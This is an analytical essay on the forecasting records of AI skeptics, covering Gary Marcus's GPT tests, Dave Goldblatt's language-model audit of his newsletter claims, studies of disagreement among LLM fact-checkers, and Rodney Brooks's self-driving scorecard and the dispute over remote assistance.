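Marcus's defence is that his examples were never meant to be permanent. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his 2022 reply to Alexander, he compared the tests to a game of twenty questions. OpenAI had refused him and Davis access to GPT-3, so a friend with access ran about 150 examples for them, which was enough to form only a good hunch about its weaknesses. He agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he said the underlying problem persisted. In Communications of the ACM he has identified it as distribution shift, the weakness he had written about in 1998.

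The written record supports Marcus on what the tests were for. When he and Davis published the 157 results in 2020, before anyone had rerun the questions on GPT-4, they called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the questions to measure progress. But in the magazine article they had used six hand-picked failures to argue that "too little has changed" since GPT-2, which those failures can't show if they can't measure progress.

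Testing new models on the same kind of problem can help distinguish a persistent error from a moved goalpost. Suppose a critic describes a kind of problem, such as getting an awkward object through an opening, clearly enough that a stranger can write new examples. The stranger writes 200 of them at a fixed level of difficulty, keeps them private and gives them to each new model. If the error is persistent, the failure rate will stay roughly the same. If the rate falls from 50 percent to 2 percent and the critic can find failures only by writing harder questions, he has moved the goalposts, unless he reports the fall.

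The critic also has to say in advance what failure rate would count as success. Marcus often writes that nobody has "robustly" solved a problem. His demand for robustness is reasonable, because a system that makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. But without a stated number, the standard for "robustly" can rise each time models improve.

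The LessWrong user who tested GPT-4 similarly asked Marcus for a new set of questions that GPT-4 would fail and GPT-5 would mostly fail too. A commenter added that if some kind of problem really will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a lasting test from it. Another thought the complaint about moved goalposts was unfair. This commenter argued that nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence, so people can only judge a claim of general intelligence by looking for important abilities that a system lacks, and each new gap is relevant however many old ones have closed. That is a good answer when the question is whether AGI has arrived. It is weaker support for a claim that neural networks have a particular flaw, because if the flaw takes a new form with each model, it may really be several different flaws.

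Davis has come closest to providing the right sort of evidence. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a test of image generators on bicycles and other objects with many parts, which he and Marcus published in December 2024, and a July 2025 rerun of experiments on unusual objects and bodies. Repeating a test on newer systems can show that the critic was wrong, although these experiments are small and Davis himself calls them informal.

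Mathematics tests the defence more strictly. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so a defender of Marcus can explain almost any correct answer by saying that the training data contained something similar. That explanation is largely unavailable for an open problem, because no training data contained its solution. The proofs of 2026 therefore count heavily against the claim that networks fail whenever they go beyond their training data, at least in mathematics. Marcus can still say that the methods were familiar, or that Lean caught the errors. The psychologist Steven Pinker allowed for a broader defence in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, but said that even success would not show that human language works like a GPT or that the models were approaching AGI.

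### Casey Newton and the comfort of skeptics

The journalist Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, made a broader criticism in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. He described two camps, one that thinks AI is "fake and sucks" and one that thinks it is real and dangerous, and worried that the first was encouraging people to ignore the danger. He associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, if ever, and that language models would "soon go the way of NFTs", the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed. Newton conceded that Marcus did not quite say AI was fake, but thought his arguments gave academic respectability to people who did.

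Marcus replied the next day. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for dangerous AI immediately, even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns. He denied holding the view that Newton associated with him, and wrote that AGI would come, though not soon, and would need hybrid systems with language models as one component. He also rejected the choice between fake AI and dangerous AI, because an unreliable system can still produce propaganda or help choose military targets. He accused Newton of mistaking a model's improvement on a particular example for a solution to a general class of errors, and wrote that all the old problems remained in causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning.

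Marcus was right that Newton had oversimplified his position. The 2022 essay already contained the hybrid argument, and Marcus's call for a global treaty on AI in his reply shows that he wasn't telling people to relax. But Newton had some basis for the comparison with NFTs. Five months earlier, in his post on AlphaProof, Marcus had written that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he added in the next sentence that it would not completely disappear. Later results also counted against his including mathematics in his list. Within eight months a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and within two years another had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

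## A language-model audit of 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

Arguments about Marcus's record usually return to the same few statements, such as the title of his 2022 essay and his seven predictions for 2024. In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this selective focus by having language models grade every testable claim in Marcus's newsletter. He reported in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked against evidence.

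The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used a similar method in December 2025, when he pasted a ten-year-old discussion from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, into ChatGPT and asked how well the comments had held up. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) called the analysis "beautiful" and suspected that a model might be much better at this job than he was.

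### How the audit worked

The 474 posts in Goldblatt's audit went back to May 2022 and contained an average of between four and five claims each. Each claim's record had a date, a one-sentence version of the claim, its type (for example, descriptive or causal), its target and a verdict. It also had a "horizon" field, presumably for a forecast's deadline.

Claude scored every claim using its own judgment of the evidence as of 2 March 2026. ChatGPT instead compared 164 themes with documents published by AI companies.

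The final reconciliation of Claude's and ChatGPT's results did not double-check every number. In *Marcus AI Claims Dataset*, the Hacker News thread about the project, Goldblatt told readers who questioned the method that the figures in his accompanying essay came from Claude alone. He described ChatGPT's work as a conservative cross-check.

A commenter called dvt objected to ChatGPT's sources because the blogs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are largely cautious corporate prose, which would hardly confirm a claim that OpenAI was doing badly. The objection is strong for claims about hype or money but weaker for technical faults, because a company is credible when it admits that its own model invents facts. Goldblatt said that the two models agreed about security vulnerabilities and about the predictions of a market bubble. The agreement about security is fairly reassuring, but company documents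 are a poor source on whether a bubble has burst.

### Hallucinations, bubbles and the passage of time

Goldblatt found that Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. Claude marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41 percent of 63 claims about a market bubble as contradicted. These percentages can't be compared directly, because a claim that wasn't contradicted wasn't necessarily supported.

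The figure for hallucinations is lower than one might expect, since everyone who graded Marcus's 2024 forecast on the subject called it true. This may be because many of the 120 claims were stronger than the claim that models invent facts. For example, a claim that companies can never fix the problem with current methods is still open.

The result for the bubble claims depends heavily on when they are graded. *'It's almost tragic'*, a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2025), reported in August 2025 that a backlash against AI was validating Marcus, after GPT-5 had disappointed people and Sam Altman had talked about a bubble. Six months later, Goldblatt wrote that the crash had not come. On 5 November 2026, Marcus announced that the bubble "may finally have popped". Two weeks after that, Anthropic raised $81 billion in a record stock-market debut, which suggests that investors had not lost interest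 in AI.

Hacker News commenter latexr asked whether Marcus had ever said when the crash would happen, and doubted that he had predicted one before early 2026. The absence of a crash by March could not contradict a claim with no deadline, so Claude could fairly have marked such a claim as unresolved or too vague to grade. But some of the 63 claims may have been more definite. Marcus's forecast that valuations could start to fall in 2025 had a deadline, and valuations rose.

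HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), a later and larger project, handles this better by separating pending and unresolvable forecasts from failed ones. It contains 14,035 forecasts from 670 Hacker News threads. By late November 2026 it had graded 5,807 forecasts that had come due, of which 41 percent "came true cleanly". The 41 percent figure is not a fair benchmark for Marcus because the dataset of his claims also includes descriptions of existing technology, which are usually easier to get right than forecasts.

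Goldblatt also reported that the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, a phrase he used in different senses. Marcus made these claims more often as the evidence against them grew, according to Goldblatt. One commenter thought the data showed Marcus becoming more accurate every year. Another agreed, but thought he had learned to criticize language models only where most people already agreed with him, while keeping his larger claims impossible to disprove.

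The rise in accuracy could also reflect the age of the claims. Claims from 2022 had almost four years to become false, while claims from January 2026 had two months. Suppose that every claim is true when Marcus makes it and that new technology makes 10 percent of the surviving claims false each year. By March 2026, about 67 percent of the claims from May 2022 would still hold, compared with 98 percent of those from January 2026. Marcus would seem to have improved a great deal even though his judgment had not changed. An auditor could avoid this problem by grading each claim at the same age, for instance one year after publication.

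### Verdicts without reasons

Goldblatt stated in the repository that language models had scored all the verdicts and no human had verified them. In the Hacker News thread, latexr wrote that the results could be all "slop", partly slop or perfectly good, and that nobody knew which. Goldblatt called this a fair critique. He had published the data so that people could check it, and he asked them to report any wrong scores. latexr refused, and asked why anybody else should do work that Goldblatt had skipped.

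At five minutes per claim, Goldblatt could have checked 200 randomly chosen verdicts in about 17 hours, compared with about 185 hours for all 2,218. If he had agreed with Claude on 80 percent of the sample, the agreement rate for the whole dataset would probably have been within about five or six percentage points of that. Readers would then have known roughly how much to trust the totals.

Even a volunteer would have had trouble checking Claude's verdicts, because the dataset stores no reasons or sources for them. dvt illustrated this with two records dated 11 February 2023, both marked "supported".

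In the first, Marcus claimed that current Level 2 self-driving worked in easy conditions and was "nowhere close to handling real-world complexity". dvt asked how Claude had reached its verdict and suggested that Waymo would probably disagree. But Level 2 systems need constant supervision by a human driver, and Waymo runs driverless taxis, so the verdict may be right and the objection mistaken. If Claude had explained its verdict in one sentence, dvt could have seen this at once, or found that Claude had made a mistake.

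The second record is harder to grade. Marcus claimed that Tesla's product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self Driving", misled customers about what the cars could do, "potentially causing accidents and deaths". dvt agreed that Tesla's marketing was deceptive but thought "supported" was too strong for a claim about deaths. Goldblatt replied that real evidence existed, including federal investigations and crashes in which the name Autopilot had been cited as a factor. He conceded that the dataset contained none of it and amounted to "Claude said so".

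The record also combines a claim that the names mislead customers, which surveys could test, with a claim that the confusion potentially kills people, which crash investigators could examine. The word "potentially" makes the second claim easy to support, since it requires only that deaths could happen. A strict grader might split the record in two, and a generous one could mark it correct based on the first claim alone.

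By the end of the exchange, Goldblatt had conceded that the dataset, though useful for grouping claims and following them over time, was not useful for auditing individual verdicts. He called it closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". That description is reasonable, but more modest than the announcement that Marcus is more right than wrong.

A human auditor can be more open about how they reached a verdict. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines the forecasts of another prominent AI skeptic and begins by disclosing possible biases. Luu had never held a strong position for or against AI progress, had found futurists' predictions generally wrong in a 2022 review of their reasoning and results, and had argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take. Readers can allow for biases they know about, but nobody knows what inclines Claude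 for or against Marcus. Its training data may well have included his newsletter, his grades for himself and his critics' replies.

### Can a language model judge claims about language models?

A language model was scoring claims about language models. Goldblatt considered this circularity the project's real weakness and had no fully satisfactory answer to it.

The circularity is especially awkward with Marcus, who has argued for years that these models are unreliable. A commenter called rvz thought that the unverified verdicts would support his case. If Claude is unreliable, its verdicts are weak evidence about Marcus's record but he is right about the technology, whereas if it can reliably grade 2,218 claims, one of his main complaints looks weaker. A model can be good at sorting claims and still occasionally invent facts, so this is not a strict paradox. How serious the problem is depends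 on how often models make mistakes at this task.

Information for Practice's *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* describes a test in which ChatGPT judged whether hundreds of scientific hypotheses were true or false. It was right about 80 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the usual correction for guessing, (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), puts ChatGPT 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score. ChatGPT also frequently contradicted itself.

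*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking company Lenz, Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, offers more detailed evidence about newer models. The study tested five leading models on 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted for checking. The models could search the web and had to rate each claim "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false". All five returned usable verdicts on 997 claims, but they all agreed on only 37 percent of these. On 23 percent, at least two models were two or more steps apart on the scale. On 34 claims, one model answered "true" and another "false".

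Claude and GPT, the two model families Goldblatt used, gave the same verdict 67 percent of the time. The models' confidence ratings were a poor measure of their reliability, since 76 percent of the ratings were 9 or 10 out of 10 despite the frequent disagreement.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect. Two models that answer "true" and "mostly true" count as disagreeing, and on 40 percent of the claims the models differed by only one step. After kostaj (2026) posted an earlier version of the study on Hacker News under the title *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a reader cited a claim that all almonds grow in California. Four models called it false and one called it misleading, so they differed mainly over the label. The earlier version used four labels and forbade explanations. According to its Hacker News announcement, at least one model dissented,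 or no majority formed, on 67 percent of claims. The later study defined its labels and allowed explanations, and the rate was still 63 percent, though the claims and models had also changed.

The size of the disagreement depends on how finely one divides the verdicts:

| Model | "True" | "True" or "mostly true" | "False" or "mostly false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 67% | 28% |
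| Gemini 3.1 Pro + Search | 60% | 67% | 28% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 60% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 73% | 25% |

Gemini would grade almost twice as many of a forecaster's claims "true" as Sonar would on the same evidence. Most of the gap disappears when neighbouring labels are combined. This supports Goldblatt's argument that the overall pattern can be informative even if individual verdicts are doubtful. It also suggests that readers should ignore small differences between his percentages, particularly where many claims are "mixed". The five models were unanimous on 54 percent of the claims that most of them called true, but on only 7 percent of those that most called mixed.

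Two models can agree and both be wrong, and *Beyond Benchmarks* had no correct answers to check their judgments against. Suppose two judges are each right about 80 percent of true-or-false claims. If they make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68 percent of the claims and be right about 94 percent of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every claim and still be right about only 80 percent. Claude and ChatGPT learned from much of the same text, so Goldblatt's cross-check probably falls between these two cases.

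It is also tempting to assume that random errors cancel out in a large dataset. They don't, because they push the totals in predictable directions. Let q be the true share of contradicted claims, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of the other claims that it wrongly marks as contradicted. The judge will report:

reported share = s·q + f·(1 − q)

Claude marked 41 percent of the bubble claims as contradicted, but the true share depends on its error rates. If Claude catches 80 percent of the contradicted claims and wrongly marks 20 percent of the others, the true share is (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 35 percent. If it wrongly marks only 5 percent of the others, the true share is 48 percent. These error rates are hypothetical, but a human check of a random sample would have provided estimates of the real ones.

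The errors may also differ by subject. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, no majority formed on 21 percent of the claims about finance, compared with 3 percent of those about technology. Each group had fewer than 60 claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is some reason to trust Goldblatt's results on technical faults more than those on bubbles.

### Adding up unequal claims

A commenter called cortesi looked through the final data and concluded that it revealed "absolutely nothing about Gary Marcus". Many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or opinions. One, apparently about a faulty image, was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". That is true, but agreeing with it doesn't show expertise. Another was that the public "hasn't quite realized what's not possible yet", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle that.

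logicprog, who used to be a fan of Marcus, made a related complaint. Most of Marcus's individual claims were correct, this commenter thought, but even the biggest AI enthusiasts would accept them. Everybody knows that models hallucinate and that users can trick them into ignoring their instructions. Marcus then used these facts to support much larger claims about the failure of the whole industry, while leaving out the progress that developers had made on the same problems. An audit can't mark a writer down for omissions, because it grades only what he wrote.

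The ChatGPT test that Todd criticized in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* is a good example, since Marcus drew a large conclusion about AGI from a few real mistakes. If an auditor divided such an argument into four observed mistakes and one conclusion, and only the conclusion was wrong, the argument would score 80 percent. Another Hacker News commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would lose value when it supported a false one. This would be closer to how people read an essay, but somebody would have to decide whether the premises supported the conclusion, which Marcus and his critics have disagreed about since 2022.

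A simple average can also give the wrong impression when every verdict is correct. Suppose a writer makes 90 minor claims, of which 75 are right, and ten major ones, of which two are right. The plain average is 77 percent. Now give each claim a weight w according to its importance, and let v be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

weighted score = sum of (w × v) / sum of w

If minor claims have a weight of 1 and major claims a weight of 20, the score is (75 + 40)/(90 + 200), or about 40 percent. The weighting alone changes the writer's result from mostly right to mostly wrong. In this example, the score falls below half once a major claim counts for more than ten minor ones.

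Econlib's *99 lead balloons* takes this idea to an extreme. It imagines an argument between someone who correctly calls 99 assets bubbles but is wrong about Bitcoin and someone who is right only about Bitcoin. The post sides with the second person, because calling something a bubble is useful only as advice about a long-term investment. Someone who put $1 into each of the 100 assets, buying Bitcoin at the $30 price the post mentions, would have lost $99 on the others but held almost $2,000 in Bitcoin, even after its price dropped below $60,000 in November 2026. The same reasoning could hurt Marcus if one AI company makes up for the collapse of many others, but it could also help him, since one real crash would matter more than dozens of early warnings.

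Counting all claims equally gives more weight to the points Marcus repeats. His 120 claims about hallucinations make up more than 5 percent of the dataset, and many of them are presumably much the same. His 63 claims about a bubble make up less than 3 percent. If he had written about hallucinations half as often, his total could have changed without any change in his opinions. Grading by theme, as ChatGPT did, reduces this problem but gives a passing remark as much weight as a subject he has written about for years.

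No weighting of the claims will satisfy everybody. A critic would give the most weight to the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which a commenter called ripped_britches described as the "one unforgivable thing" Marcus got wrong. A company deciding whether to let a chatbot talk to its customers would care more about his warnings on reliability and security. An auditor could at least choose a rule before seeing the verdicts, such as giving extra weight to claims in headlines, and report the result with and without it. Goldblatt told ripped_britches that Marcus's overall accuracy was "a distraction", and that the differences between kinds of claim were more revealing.

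### Grading an archive and grading a list

Marcus's own grades cover only 24 predictions across his lists for 2024 and 2025. He has also graded an essay as a whole. In early 2025 he called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* "bang on" in most respects, but conceded that it had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. An auditor who split that essay into separate claims could mark dozens of them correct and still mark its most famous claim wrong.

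Marcus's two lists are better evidence of his ability to forecast than Goldblatt's archive, because he chose the predictions before he knew the outcomes and they all had the same one-year deadline. The archive includes many statements about the present, such as the one about Level 2 self-driving, which test his accuracy as a commentator. But it also covers forecasts that aren't on either list, such as his remark that generative AI would "soon flame out", which was bolder than any of the listed predictions. His self-grades of 100 and 94 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Goldblatt's percentages.

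Marcus did not join the Hacker News discussion and has made no known public reply to the audit. The first commenter looked forward to a rebuttal, but another asked why he would need one when the data backed up so many of his claims. Marcus answers critics when he feels misrepresented, and in his reply to Casey Newton he admitted that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on". Goldblatt's audit would be more awkward to answer, because he could accept its favourable verdict only by trusting a language model's judgment.

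## Rodney Brooks's scorecard and the argument over what counts as self-driving

Rodney Brooks's predictions should be easier to grade than Marcus's, because almost every one includes a year. Critics still accuse him of grading himself too generously. The main dispute is about San Francisco, where Google's sister company Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks had not expected a service like this before 2032. He denies that he was wrong. In his view the cars are not driverless, because Waymo's staff can send them instructions remotely.

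### How the colours work

Brooks's list has 43 entries in three tables, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) explains how he colours them. Green means a prediction was accurate, red that it was too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he had said) and blue that it was too optimistic. A "no earlier than" date turns green if the year arrives and the event has not happened. If it still hasn't happened years later, he may change the green to a pale blue to admit that he had expected it sooner.

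A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the technology arrives early. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a Hacker News thread about that year's review, the commenter rexreed complained that "no earlier than 2025" for flying cars would still be right if they arrived in 2060. Another commenter, Denzel, replied that the dates were a response to what executives were promising in 2017. Brooks reprints those promises every year, and by his count, none of the eighteen that had come due by January 2026 had come true. Denzel's reply is fair, but Brooks would have beaten the executives with almost any later date, so their failure shows that he was right to doubt them but is little evidence that he chose the right years.

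Brooks often faults himself for being too optimistic. He predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. He first marked this as correct, but in 2022 he changed the mark to too optimistic and asked whether he deserved any credit, since nobody was working on the idea. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 green marks and only one red. The red mark was for a prediction about venture capitalists, who saw through the hype about deep learning sooner than he expected.

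Brooks's overall verdict is that his list held up well but was "a little too optimistic". That was fairly easy for him to admit, because it means progress was even slower than a well-known skeptic had predicted, which supports his general view. How he treats a technology that seems to have arrived early is a better test of his fairness.

Journalists and bloggers have mostly publicized Brooks's marks without regrading his predictions, so their coverage is not independent evidence that the marks are right. Slashdot, a technology news site, described several of his spaceflight predictions in 2023 and wrote that the deadlines had passed, "making the predictions accurate". In one of those predictions, Brooks also said that tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026. Slashdot softened this to "perhaps by 2026", and Brooks has since conceded that his forecast was too optimistic. The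 Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) welcomed him as someone who could put the hype in perspective, and the columnist Michael Hiltzik later wrote that "we should be thankful" for him. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarized the scorecard in blog posts on robotics and on self-driving cars.

### Four predictions about taxis

Brooks expected driverless taxis to spread in stages, starting with services that used fixed stops, like buses.

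| Prediction of 1 January 2018 | No earlier than | What Brooks has concluded |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct, but "wildly optimistic" |
| Such services over a wider area in 10 major US cities, with the cars also used with drivers at other times | 2025 | Unlikely before 2050, because of the dual use |
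| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Driverless taxi service in one major US city with arbitrary stops | 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" |

The last prediction, which is the disputed one, describes a service that would let passengers get in and out wherever they liked, though it might cover only part of the city. Brooks added in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already do this.

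Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking himself as too pessimistic. The category is for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what everyone was expecting. His reasons were that humans were still in the loop and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they would stop. Waymo sometimes dropped him half a block from his house, even in the rain.

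Brooks gave 2022 for the first taxi service in his original post, but his later scorecards list 2021. He maintains that he has never changed the wording or the dates. The discrepancy looks like a copying error, since he waited until January 2022 to call the prediction correct. The earlier year is slightly easier to get right, but the grade is the same either way because San Francisco's first paid service, run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, began in 2022.

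### When Brooks ruled out remote help

A remote helper looks at images from the car's cameras and gives the car general instructions. If the car is stuck behind a parked truck, for example, the helper may tell it to go around in the next lane. The car still does its own steering and braking.

Brooks's 2018 introduction to his self-driving predictions did not mention such helpers. It did mention the "actual unoccupied cars" that Waymo had just begun running in Phoenix, and a tweet that called them the first "driverless driverless cars". A reader could reasonably have concluded that "driverless" meant unoccupied.

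Brooks was more specific in a January 2019 comment on the first taxi prediction, where he wrote that a truly driverless service would have no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". In January 2022 he added that in 2018 the term had meant that there was "no one in the loop at a company office". Both comments came before San Francisco had a paid driverless service, so he did not invent the rule to avoid a bad mark over Waymo. But he wrote them after the prediction, and the 2019 comment is narrower than the rule he now uses, because it excludes remote operation but not remote advice.

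Brooks took three Cruise rides on one evening in May 2022, and in his next scorecard he called the service "truly driverless". In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, that they often resolved a problem before the human had looked at it, and that many other requests took only seconds. Brooks (2024) then ruled that the service was "NOT DRIVERLESS" and admitted that he was embarrassed to have been fooled. He assumed that Waymo's service was not driverless either until the company clearly stated otherwise.

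Brooks had a good reason to change this verdict, because he had learned a new fact. But even he, an expert on robots, could not tell from inside the car that people were helping it, though he had taken almost forty Cruise rides in 2023. The remote help is crucial if the prediction was about what the machine could do alone, but it should not affect the grade if the prediction was about the service a passenger could get, as his comparison with Uber suggests.

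Brooks says remote help matters because the point of a driverless taxi is to avoid paying a driver, and paying remote staff uses up some of the savings. A commenter called kqr accepted this but doubted that it mattered much. kqr argued that automation spread in factories because one operator could run eight machines, not because the machines needed no operator.

Vogt's figures support kqr's argument. If each car needs help 4 percent of the time, one helper can serve 25 cars on average, and at 2 percent the number rises to 50. The real number would be lower, since requests do not arrive evenly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day, and so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that they blocked intersections. Brooks cites this as evidence that the service still depends heavily on people, and it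 does show that a company has to staff for emergencies as well as average days.

Brooks could make a better argument from his original post. He wrote in 2018 that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Since that condition was in the original post, he can't be accused of adding it later. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but revenue alone doesn't show whether its taxis were profitable. As jsnell pointed out in the 2025 thread, Waymo had published no official figures that would settle the question, and outside estimates depended on assumptions about how fast the cars wear out and how often they carry passengers.

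### Could any Waymo pass?

The commenter sashank_1509 began the criticism in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) by arguing that Brooks's standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Even if Waymo needed help only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could say that the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024 would require 3.26 billion interventions at that rate, and that this was clearly not self-driving. The commenter thought Brooks could keep claiming to be right until Waymo disconnected its cars from the internet.

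The Cruise episode partly answers this criticism. Brooks accepted Cruise's taxi service as driverless when he believed that nobody was helping the cars, so he can imagine a service that meets his definition. But sashank_1509 was right that Brooks has never said how much help he would allow. His rule seems to allow none, and a company is unlikely to give up a cheap way of rescuing stuck cars just to satisfy a definition.

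Others defended the strict rule. The commenter mvdtnz wrote that if humans are operating the cars, the cars "simply are not self driving by any sensible definition". Another commenter, munchler, countered that by the same logic, a car that keeps itself in its lane is not human-driven, because the machine does some of the driving. Both arguments treat a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. A third, laweijfmvo, suggested a more useful test, accepting Waymo as self-driving unless somebody could prove that humans intervened several times per ride.

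The harshest critic was gwern, who called Brooks's complaints about Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". The complaints included cars honking at each other in a parking lot and vandals attacking a car, neither of which is much evidence about whether the cars can drive. gwern also accused Brooks of doing his best to talk only about Tesla, whose system was much weaker. That was unfair, because the 2025 scorecard has a long section on Waymo, in which Brooks reported that the company had provided 4 million rides in 2024 and that its cars took turns "pretty well" at four-way stops.

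A year later, in another Hacker News thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". bhelkey cited Waymo and Brooks's prediction that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. Brooks had ruled out small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can only scramble. bhelkey objected that the prediction had not mentioned children or useful work.

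LeifCarrotson replied that these robots charge through clutter rather than navigate around it, and asked whether a 1990s radio-controlled car with its trigger taped down would count too. This is a better defence than Brooks's own, because it relies on the prediction's wording. bhelkey said they would have agreed if Brooks had written that. The grade is probably right, but Brooks supported it with conditions he added afterwards.

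One commenter thought Brooks's prediction that no flying car would be on sale before 2036 was about to fail, because the company Alef had begun manufacturing one. But Alef expected regulators to limit its vehicle to about 25 miles per hour on public roads, and Brooks had written in 2018 that a flying car must be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can. That definition seems to rule Alef's vehicle out. If he had defined "driverless" as carefully, much of the argument over Waymo would not have happened.

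### What a disengagement measures

bhelkey supported the charge about Waymo with figures from California. In 2024, Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, about 28,000. bhelkey took both numbers from a website that covers the industry, and nobody in the thread compared them with the state's own tables, so they are best treated as approximate.

Even if the disengagement figures are exact, they don't count the remote help that Brooks objects to. California's testing rules define a disengagement as the car leaving autonomous mode because the technology has failed or a person has to take control for safety. When a remote worker tells a car to go around a truck, the car stays in autonomous mode, so there is no disengagement to report. The figures also come from testing, often with a safety driver on board, rather than from the passenger taxi service.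 A car could go 10,000 miles between disengagements while needing remote advice every five miles, or about 2,000 times.

Another reason for caution is that companies test in different places and under different conditions, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a more capable car. Zoox's figure is nearly three times as good as Waymo's, although Zoox had a far smaller service.

A commenter called strange_quark, who claimed to have worked with such systems, told bhelkey that remote help does not count as a disengagement and that its frequency is a closely guarded secret. bhelkey had not known this and partly changed their position. They would not call a system fully self-driving if it needed help every 5 to 10 minutes, as Cruise's reportedly had, or even every 10 to 20 minutes. But they thought Waymo had seemed much better than Cruise in 2023, and nobody had the data to settle the question.

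Brooks's own numbers are no more reliable. In January 2025 he wrote that remote input happened every one to two miles "in all cases so far deployed", which is more often than the *New York Times* had reported for Cruise. A year later he wrote that it was "believed to be every few miles". One commenter, sashank_1509, had heard from friends that Waymo's figure was more than 100 miles. Another, Animats, argued that it could not be every mile or two, because passengers would notice the car stopping to wait. Vogt's earlier explanation that Cruise's cars often asked for help before they were certain to need it weakens this argument.

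Brooks also wrote in 2026 that "self-driving" had implicitly meant "level 4" in 2018. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car does all the driving within a limited area and set of conditions and never needs a person to take over. He argues that cars with remote helpers don't meet this standard. But since 2021, SAE International, the engineering society that maintains the scale, has distinguished remote driving from remote assistance, and a level 4 car is allowed to receive assistance. The level 4 definition therefore doesn't exclude Waymo as clearly as Brooks suggests.

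### Grading the taxis three ways

A strict definition of driverless allows no human help during a ride, while a loose one requires only that nobody in the car is there to drive or supervise it. A grader could choose a middle definition that allows remote advice as long as at least nine in ten rides finish without any. If a typical ride is four miles, that means roughly one piece of advice every 40 miles. Cruise's reported rate would fail this test, and the rate that sashank_1509 had heard for Waymo would pass.

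| Prediction | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service, no earlier than 2021 | Right | Right | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city |
| 10 cities, no earlier than 2025 | Right | Right | Right |
| 50 cities, no earlier than 2028 | Very likely right | Very likely right | Very likely right |
| Arbitrary stops in one city, no earlier than 2032 | Still open | Depends on Waymo's rate | Wrong by about eight years |

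In 2019, Waymo started running taxis without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix that few people would call a major city. Waymo operated in three cities at the start of 2025 and five by the end, so the grades for the predictions about 10 and 50 cities do not depend on how anyone defines driverless.

The dispute affects one entry out of 43, and Brooks's claim that his list held up well would still hold if that entry were marked red, which makes his reluctance to accept a red mark harder to understand. He was too pessimistic judging by the prediction's wording and the comparison with Uber. Under his condition about sustainable businesses, the prediction is still open and will prove wrong if Waymo becomes clearly profitable before 2032, with or without remote helpers. Either grade would be defensible, but "hemming and hawing" avoids choosing between them.

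Brooks made the problem worse in July 2026, when he relaxed his rule for the prediction about 50 cities because "the world has changed out from under me" (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Services like Waymo's would now count for that prediction even if a remote human could intervene, but cars with a safety driver in a front seat would not. Waymo hoped to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have had to add 40 more in 2027 to prove him wrong, so the change did not put his prediction at risk.

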